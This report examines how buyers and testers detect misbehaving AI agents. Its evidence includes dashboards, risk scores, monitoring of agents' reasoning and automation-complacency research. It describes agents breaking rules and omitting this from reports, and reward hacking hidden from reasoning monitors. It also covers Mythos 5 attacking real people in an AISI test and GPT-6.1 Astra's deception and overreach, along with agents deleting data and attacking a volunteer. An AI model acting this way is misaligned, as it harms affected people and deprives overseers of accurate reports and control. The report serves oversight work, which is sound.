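| Stated confidence, final | Wrong final answers | End of the run | 0.85 on average in research; 0.51–0.58 when a second agent reviewed code | Which finished runs to check or repeat |

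## Can a dashboard reveal misaligned behaviour?

Run length, stated confidence and tool errors can help a buyer find runs that failed. But an agent can complete a task by breaking a rule, and most of those signals would make that run look successful.

Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any return made more than 30 days after delivery. It also sets the agent a target of closing 90% of refund requests without human help. In one month, 150 of 1,000 requests are late, so the agent can close at most 85% on its own if it follows the rule. Instead, it approves 50 of the late returns itself, tells those customers they are within the policy, and meets the target. The 50 refunds average £60 each and cost the shop £3,000.

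When an agent breaks a rule but still gives customers what they asked for, its misaligned behaviour is harder to see than most honest mistakes, because no software error occurs and the agent's report omits the broken rule.

A mistake could leave the same records. An agent that misread delivery dates would also approve some late returns. But if the misreadings were random, it would send some valid returns to the manager too. If all 50 errors help the agent reach its target, that suggests the target is the cause, although a software fault could also push every error in that direction, for instance by giving the agent the date of the customer's latest order. The shop could drop the target for a week and see whether the improper approvals stop.

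### The late refunds on six displays

| Display | What it would show | Would it reveal the broken rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 1,000 requests, about the usual number | No |
| Technical health | No errors in the 50 runs | No |
| Outcome scores | 90% closed without a person, up from 85%, and probably happier customers | No, and the agent would appear to have improved |
| Risk flags | Nothing, because the agent used its own valid permissions | Only if someone had written a flag for late refunds |
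| Configuration and ownership | When someone set the 90% target, if the changelog covers instructions | No, but it would help explain the cause |
| Traces | An old delivery date, a refund and no manager's approval, if the log has those fields | Yes, to a reviewer who knows the 30-day rule |

A reviewer who opened 20 of the month's traces at random would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. They would then have to notice the old delivery date, even though the agent's note beside it describes the return as valid.

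The outcome score could do the most harm. A manager who compared this agent's 90% with the 85% of an agent that obeyed the rule might well keep the agent that broke it.

### How an agent risk score works

Risk scores seem the natural place to look for misaligned behaviour. Microsoft's score comes from Insider Risk Management, a product that companies also use to spot employees who might leak data. Microsoft (2026) described the method in a reply on an event page in May. The software collects signals from the agent's activity, such as its responses, the data it opens and what it shares. It compares these with "policy-defined indicators" and with baselines of normal behaviour, then combines the results into a score and assigns the agent a risk level. A customer replied to ask what the indicators were and whether any documentation explained them.

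Microsoft's reply gave no formula, but a simple score of this type might be

$$R = \sum_i w_i \max\!\left(0, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) + \sum_j v_j I_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is today's count of activity $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its usual mean and standard deviation. $I_j$ is 1 if the agent has done item $j$ on the policy's list and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ and $v_j$ are weights.

Such a score would catch some serious problems. If the refund agent normally opens 50 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 100 would be ten standard deviations above average. Emailing a confidential file to an outside address even once could also trigger an indicator.

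The late refunds would probably not register. Suppose the agent approves 25 refunds a day on average, again with a standard deviation of 5. Fifty improper refunds a month add fewer than two a day, or about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the agent approved all 150 late returns, the daily count would rise by only one standard deviation, and a rise at least that large happens by chance about one day in six. The score may not count refunds at all. Microsoft's definition of a risky agent covers policy violations but puts most weight on the data an agent generates or accesses.

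Bad behaviour can also become part of the baseline. If the agent has approved late returns since its first day, the software treats those approvals as normal. If the software keeps updating the baseline, an agent that suddenly starts reading twice as many customer records as it needs will stand out at first but look normal a month or two later.

Choosing a more specific signal would help far more than adjusting the weights. The number of late refunds without a manager's approval should be zero every day, so the first one would stand out. But the software can count them only if someone has given it the shop's rule and the delivery dates. The choice of signals matters more when the score can trigger action automatically, and Microsoft lists blocking risky agents as a policy that administrators can automate.

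### Reasoning text as a warning

An agent's written reasoning may be the clearest evidence that it recognised a rule and broke it anyway. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and recognised that it could comply safely by refusing. It then broke the rule and left this out of its answer, so the user would have thought it was working properly. Someone reading the reasoning could have seen the violation.

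This kind of monitoring works only if the agent keeps writing such things down, and training can change that. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.

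During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

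A buyer who saw only the first figure could easily take it for good news. If a dashboard tracked how often words such as "workaround" or "cheat" appeared in agents' reasoning, and the number fell by 61% after the vendor updated the model, the buyer couldn't tell from the graph whether the agents had stopped taking shortcuts or had only stopped discussing them. Google could tell because it also examined the solutions.

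Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would find nine fewer at the end, although the model had taken 26 more. This is only an illustration, because Google measured signs of hacking and did not publish a count of hacks. Still, it suggests that most of the 61% fall came from a change in wording, since the number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%.

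Google also looked at a comparable run after the graders could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking-related words appeared at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that a deployed agent has this problem. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

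That policy may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early experiments in toy settings, reports that penalising a model when its final answer admitted a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. A vendor could therefore make the reasoning less informative by training its agents to write better-looking reports. Buyers can't see how a vendor trained a model, so they should treat a drop in reasoning alerts after an update as unexplained until they have checked some of the work.

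### How AISI found misconduct in its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, in which agents had to find protected data in simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test in ten of the runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 was trying to solve the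 challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The maintainer, who had none of AISI's records, had refused the code.

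AISI had the traces it needed to understand the misconduct, but it had no system built to monitor the agents while they worked. Its alarm responded to unusual network traffic. A similar alarm at the shop would not go off, because the refund agent would make improper payments through the same approved tool as proper ones.

After the incident, AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

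### What AISI's follow-up found about reasoning

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on why the agent had done this. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. The AISI team wanted to know whether that was a reasonable inference.

The team summarised the record of the incident up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code, so that it could resume work from the summary. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the agent continue in a harmless simulation, and separately asked it whether the attack was within its task. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16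 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

A buyer might test an agent by asking it about company policy, but correct answers are weak evidence that the agent will follow the policy. The refund agent could answer every question about the 30-day rule correctly and still approve late returns when it has a target to meet.

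The reasoning text was also an unreliable sign of an attack. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the transcripts with an attack also contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that checked only for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for concluding that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. The team listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

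This kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor that trusts it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own analysis of a separate incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. At the shop, the agent might write that a customer "probably received the parcel late", and a reviewer who didn't check the delivery record would think the decision was considerate.

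The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. These rates come from hard security challenges with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in customer service.

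Low rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models behaved better, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the team could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. A clean record can therefore reflect a lack of opportunity. If the shop's agent has never made an improper refund with a £50 limit, that is only weak evidence of what it would do with a £500 limit.

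Despite these problems, the AISI team considered the reasoning text crucial to understanding the incident. It was much more useful for investigating a case staff already knew about than for finding one.

### OpenAI's withheld model

OpenAI found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it, and confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model in October as planned. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

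Two of the things a buyer most needs to know about an agent are whether it stays within its permitted scope and whether it reports its work honestly. The dashboards described earlier measure neither directly. A tester needs a list of what the agent may do to check its scope, and a separate record of what it did to check its reports. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help, so it might well have looked like an upgrade on a dashboard of completed tasks.

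### What testers can see and buyers cannot

| | Testers at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic | A typical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | AISI read the full text for every model it analysed | Often a summary, or nothing |
| Runs | Large archives of transcripts, which they can search | The runs that the dashboard covers |
| Repeating a case | They can change one fact, or swap the model, and run it again | Difficult with live customers and payments |
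| Response | They can stop the test or withhold the model | It can block the agent and complain to the vendor |
| Rules and results | They often have to work out what the agent understood its task to be | It writes the rules and can check its own ledger |

Full access doesn't guarantee quick discovery. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

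Anthropic had found those cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff came across that set while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had made the model and held the records, yet it took about seven months to find the incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious.

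Few buyers have the resources for a search like that, but most would not need one. The shop has 1,000 refunds a month, a written policy and a ledger. It can find all 50 improper refunds by comparing delivery dates with payment dates and manager approvals, without reading any of the agent's reasoning. Violations are much harder for buyers to detect when the rule is vague or the forbidden act leaves no trace in their own systems, as when an agent reads a file it had no reason to open.

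### Failures of deployed agents

The AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic cases all came from tests. Public accounts of agents in everyday use come mostly from the people affected, who posted about what happened or spoke to reporters.

| Failure | Who noticed | By what means | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, April 2025: the software company's AI support agent invented a rule limiting subscribers to one device | Customers | They posted its email reply online, and the company said that no such rule existed | Within hours of the posts |
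| Replit, July 2025: a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | Jason Lemkin, the user | Lemkin found the data missing and questioned the agent | Apparently within a day |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025: Google's coding agent destroyed files while trying to move them to a folder that did not exist | Anuraag Gupta, the user | Gupta looked for the files | During the same session |
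| OpenClaw, February 2026: a personal agent deleted emails after its owner had told it to ask first | Summer Yue, the owner, who works on AI safety at Meta | Yue was watching its messages on a phone | As it happened, but Yue had to run to the computer to stop it |
| OpenClaw, February 2026: an agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code | Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer | The agent posted a link in the public discussion of the code | Apparently within a day |

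These cases include both mistakes and misaligned behaviour. Gemini CLI made an honest error when it acted as though it had created the new folder. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Yue's case is less clear because the agent may no longer have had the instruction to ask first. By Yue's account, the software dropped that instruction while condensing a long conversation.

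None of the five accounts describes anyone discovering the problem through a dashboard alert. This is weak evidence against dashboards, because at least three of the agents belonged to individuals who probably had no monitoring product. The Cursor case and the article about Shambaugh are more informative, because outsiders noticed those problems before the people running the agents acted. The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh later wrote anonymously that they had not read the article before it went online.

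A list like this also has a strong selection bias. People can't report failures they don't notice, and they are more likely to publicise a deleted database than a refund that was three days too late. Suppose agents cause 100 failures that visibly destroy something and 900 that quietly break a rule. If people notice and report 90% of the first kind and 2% of the second, the public will hear of 90 visible failures and 18 quiet ones. Visible failures would make up 83% of known failures but only 10% of all failures.

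The same bias makes discovery look faster than it is, because a failure from early 2026 that takes a year to find can't appear in a table compiled in December 2026. The table also doesn't show how often these agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs in which they followed instructions.

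## Why do people monitoring reliable automation miss its failures?

People can miss quiet failures even when the evidence is on the screen. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines and have found that steady, reliable machines are hard to monitor well. People overlook rare events, turn to other work, wait for instructions from the machine, and stop responding to alarms that are usually false. These habits have different causes, and different dashboard features encourage them.

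### Rare events in a long list

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the longer they watched their screens, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiments, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

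Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one they are unsure of, or stop looking. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which the review describes, supports the reluctance explanation. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six discs and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the rest. Depending on the condition, between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. When larger discs were rare, people found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later studied the same tendency in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage, where it is called the low-prevalence effect.

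On a dashboard, a long list of runs that nearly all went well encourages this. The shop's 2% failure rate matches the rarest condition in the disc experiment. A clerk who has just opened 60 good refunds may see an odd order number in the next one and assume there is an explanation. In other experiments, people who first practised with frequent targets did better even after targets became rare, which is one argument for planting known errors among the runs.

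But a clerk reads refunds at their own pace and can look at one twice. Experiments with more complicated displays have also produced conflicting results. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people who watched between 6 and 36 sources missed signals throughout, but their performance barely declined over several hours.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. That overstates a 10% decline, but Bainbridge's next point doesn't depend on the exact figure. If people can't watch reliably, an alarm has to do it for them, and then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but "people can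 write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, the clerk can tick a box each morning to confirm looking at the dashboard without noticing what it shows.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, if an agent retries a failing order lookup five times and then succeeds, the completion rate stays the same, and the shop learns of the fault only when the lookup stops working altogether.

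### Attention that moves to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty people operated a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

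After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. The constant group included people whose system was consistently poor, so steady performance may encourage complacency even when it isn't very good.

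When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The failures were evidently visible, and people missed them in the main experiment because the steering and fuel tasks took their attention.

The main concern with dashboards here is a summary figure that barely changes and that someone checks between other tasks. A manager who sees a 70% resolution rate every Monday has little reason to open the conversations behind it, and usually has other work to do. Buyers often deploy agents so that employees can do other things, so most buyers will be closer to the multitask condition than to the monitoring-only one.

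People may miss failures even when monitoring is their only task if the automation's work is hard to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review that found over-reliance among people with a single task, especially when they struggled to verify what the automation had done. Deciding which of two orders a customer meant takes more thought than watching a gauge.

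### Waiting for a prompt

People can also come to depend on a system to tell them when to act. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automatic aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

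There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction in six more.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

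People with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while people without it missed 3% of them. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is an error of commission. Both errors are forms of automation bias, in which people rely on a system's alerts and instructions, or the lack of them, instead of looking for evidence themselves.

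People using the aid still gave more correct responses overall, with about 11 more on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event. That ratio is rough because Skitka scored the two groups of events differently, but it shows why overall accuracy isn't enough to judge whether an aid is worth having.

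Too much faith in the aid doesn't fully explain the errors, because the students depended on it even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Knowing that a system makes mistakes may help, but it is not enough. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 93% of people warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. These figures are self-reported, and someone can notice a few errors and still accept many others.

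An empty exceptions column on a dashboard can cause errors of omission, because the clerk takes the absence of a flag to mean that the refund is fine. A recommended action, such as "approve", can cause errors of commission. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate. In a 2010 synthesis that Romeo and Conti cite, Parasuraman and Manzey treated them as overlapping results of the same attention and decision-making processes. The distinction is still useful to a buyer, because giving the clerk fewer other tasks would leave more attention for the dashboard but wouldn't correct a misleading recommendation.

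### Alarms that are usually false

After checking many false alarms, people respond to later alarms more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. They ignore warnings the system gave, unlike people who rely on the system to warn them and miss a failure when it doesn't.

A more reliable agent can make the problem worse. Suppose the vendor reduces the failure rate of the shop's agent from 2% of runs to 0.2%, while the flag still fires on 60% of failures and 5% of good runs. The table compares 10,000 runs at each failure rate.

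| | Failure rate 2% | Failure rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a flag | 120 | 12 |
| Good runs with a flag | 490 | 499 |
| Total flags | 610 | 511 |
| Flags that mark a failure | 1 in 5 | 1 in 43 |

The clerk has almost as many flags to open but finds a tenth as many failures, and might understandably start closing flags unread. If the shop raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, more failures will go unflagged, and the clerk may again start to assume that no flag means no problem.

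Requests for permission can have the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. If an agent asks before every refund, a £400 request for the wrong order looks much like the 40 proper requests before it. The dashboard feature most likely to cause this fatigue is therefore a long queue of flags or approval prompts that all have the same colour and wording.

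### Do experts do better with AI?

Most of the classic experiments used simulators and people without professional experience of the task. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, marked 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in another, where only one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the teacher would give.

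When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. These raw averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

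Teachers made large errors even when the number on the screen was labelled as human and they had a list that nearly gave them the answer. Seeing the number first seems to have shifted their judgement towards it, and labelling it as AI added a smaller effect when the number was harsh. A dashboard that shows a quality score before the reviewer has read the case could shift the reviewer's judgement in the same way.

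The researchers suggest that teachers left harsh marks alone because they considered the AI competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's in both versions, so this explanation needs more evidence. The effects were larger among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, but the differences between some groups could be chance. The experiment involved a single exercise and no record of the AI's past accuracy, so it can't show how teachers would behave after a year of seeing the AI mark well.

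If the pattern also holds for refunds, clerks may accept an agent's refusals too readily because refusals can look rigorous. Wrongful refusals would be especially hard to find later, since they leave no entry in the payment ledger.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, tested whether people check less when they believe the AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. The candidates' real maths scores were available from an international survey of adult skills, so he could tell whether each decision was right. One group of recruiters received recommendations from an AI tool described as about 85% accurate, a second from one described as about 75% accurate, and a third from a perfect one. A fourth group had no AI.

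The paper dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and its tools weren't language models or agents. They only recommended whether to interview a candidate. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 post from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, nevertheless presents the result as a lesson for companies that use agents.

Recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendation more often and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker tool. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Recruiters with the weaker tool also improved over time, perhaps because its mistakes gave them more reason to think about when to disagree.

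The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point difference between the tools is small, and the statistically significant result used a different measure that included recruiters' confidence. The tools' descriptions also differed in both percentages and wording (one had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to.

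Collins also noticed that the better tool would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had accepted its advice. Their changes lowered accuracy by more than ten points. In this experiment, they seem to have checked the better tool too much, or at least poorly.

### What explanations add

Vendors often respond to concerns about over-reliance by showing the agent's reasons beside each action. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants, and found that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Technical explanations can be too hard to evaluate, and simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

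The explanation "Customer reported damage; order matches the email" is short and easy to understand, so a clerk may accept it without opening the email. An explanation that showed both of the customer's orders and required the clerk to identify which one arrived broken would do more to encourage checking. Romeo and Conti favour explanations that lead people to verify the answer themselves, because putting more effort into verification reduced complacency in some studies.

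The review covers many professions and kinds of AI, and the results conflict. It also leaves out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. It gives buyers good reason not to assume that explanations will help, but it doesn't show that every explanation fails.

### When less checking makes sense

Collins's criticism raises a wider objection to treating complacency as a fault. Checking costs money, and if a system is rarely wrong, a sensible person will check it less. Suppose a check costs $c$, the chance that a run is wrong is $p$, the check catches a share $d$ of wrong runs, and a wrong run costs $L$. Then a check pays for itself if

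$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose the clerk takes three minutes to check a refund and costs the shop £16 an hour, so each check costs £0.80. The clerk catches 90% of wrong refunds, and the shop loses the full amount of a wrong refund.

| Refund | Chance it is wrong | Expected saving from a check | Worth £0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 2% | £0.72 | No |
| £400 | 2% | £7.20 | Yes |
| £400 | 0.2% | £0.72 | No |

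On these numbers, the shop is right not to check every £40 refund, and if the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the shop can also stop checking every £400 refund. Checking is even less worthwhile if the clerk sometimes reverses good refunds, as the recruiters overrode good advice.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model uses similar reasoning. The worker can make the effort to find the right answer or accept the machine's recommendation. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the worker and the effort of checking takes away 0.1. The worker then checks only when the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With a machine that is right half the time, the worker always checks, gets every case right and nets 0.9 points per case. With one that is right 95% of the time, the worker never checks, so accuracy falls to 95%, but the worker is better off, averaging 0.95 points per case.

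But the worker and the buyer may have different incentives to check. If the clerk has to close 100 cases a day and never hears about wrong refunds, checking takes the clerk's time while the shop gets the benefit. It could then be rational for the clerk to stop checking, even if the missed errors are expensive for the shop.

The calculation is also unreliable for rare, costly failures. Suppose one run in 100,000 sends the customer database to a stranger, at a cost of £500,000. The expected loss is £5 per run, so a check that caught half of these failures would save an average of £2.50 per run and be worth making. But a shop with 12,000 runs a year has an 89% chance of seeing no such failure that year. Someone who judged the risk from that experience would conclude that $p$ is zero and stop checking.

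After a year of 12,000 runs without a failure, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 4,000, but a rate that high would still mean an expected loss of £125 per run. The formula also treats $d$, the share of failures the clerk catches, as fixed, although the experiments on rare targets suggest that people catch a smaller share as failures become less common. If the clerk caught only 10% of the database leaks, a check would save £0.50 and no longer be worthwhile. The shop would do better to prevent the agent from exporting the database than to ask someone to watch for it.

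Ten clerks tend to make different mistakes on different days, but one agent may handle every refund with the same model and instructions, so a faulty update can affect them all at once. Suppose that once in ten years, an update makes every refund £40 too high, and the shop doesn't notice until it checks its accounts a month later. At 1,000 refunds a month, that costs £40,000.

Averaged over ten years, this fault affects 0.83% of refunds, and by the formula a check saves only £0.30, so the shop would decide not to check anything. But the formula counts only the saving on the refund examined, when finding one wrong refund could lead the shop to stop the agent and prevent hundreds more. If the clerk checked a random 5% of refunds, the shop would expect to find the fault after about 22 bad refunds, which would cost it around £900. The checks would cost £4,800 over the ten years and save about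 £39,000.

People can reasonably check a reliable agent less, as long as they don't stop completely. Gradually checking less makes sense for ordinary refunds, but people may keep cutting back until nobody is looking when an update goes wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

The calculation also assumes that the clerk will always be able to catch 90% of wrong refunds. Bainbridge argued that operators lose their skills when they only monitor a process, because people remember knowledge better when they use it often, and they develop judgement by seeing the results of their decisions. When something goes wrong, the situation is likely to be unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than before. Operators in manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

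Bainbridge was also concerned that later generations of monitors would not have learned the work by doing it by hand, as the first had. The shop's current clerk may recognise an odd refund after handling thousands of them. A replacement who has only approved the agent's decisions would have to learn what a wrong refund looks like from the few that are discovered.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents give users fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the underlying work, all of which users need to judge what an agent has done. Users must also get the task finished while deciding whether each step is safe. The paper describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents to win approval from tired users, and the agents learn to write confident, easily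 skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely.

This position paper uses other people's research to support a recommendation and reports no new experiment. Some of that research is only loosely related to oversight. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show they would be worse at spotting an agent's errors. Another found that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Those shortcuts are risky, but people can take them without having lost any skill. A more direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and count how many of an agent's errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more research on the decline they describe.

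They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Some adaptation seems possible, since the recruiters with the weaker AI did learn to work with it better, but they could study each résumé and form their own view of the candidate. A clerk who approves the £400 refund for the coffee machine and never hears about it again will probably approve the next one a little faster.

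## Do people catch an agent's errors when they review its trace?

A clerk who opens the trace of the £400 refund can see evidence of the mistake in the customer's email, the order the agent picked and the amount it paid. Most research on complacency studied cockpits, radar screens and other older automation, but in 2026 several teams tested whether people find errors when they review the work of AI agents. In the two main experiments, people caught 54% and 39% of the hidden errors, and they were often confident in their judgment when they missed one.

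### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run for Microsoft Research, with 12 people in each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a research tool with an agent that browses the web. The agent's trace shows the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and a series of screenshots.

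In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, and the researchers then checked the final results.

| Task | Wrong final results | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| List a website's tuna appetisers in a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
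| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

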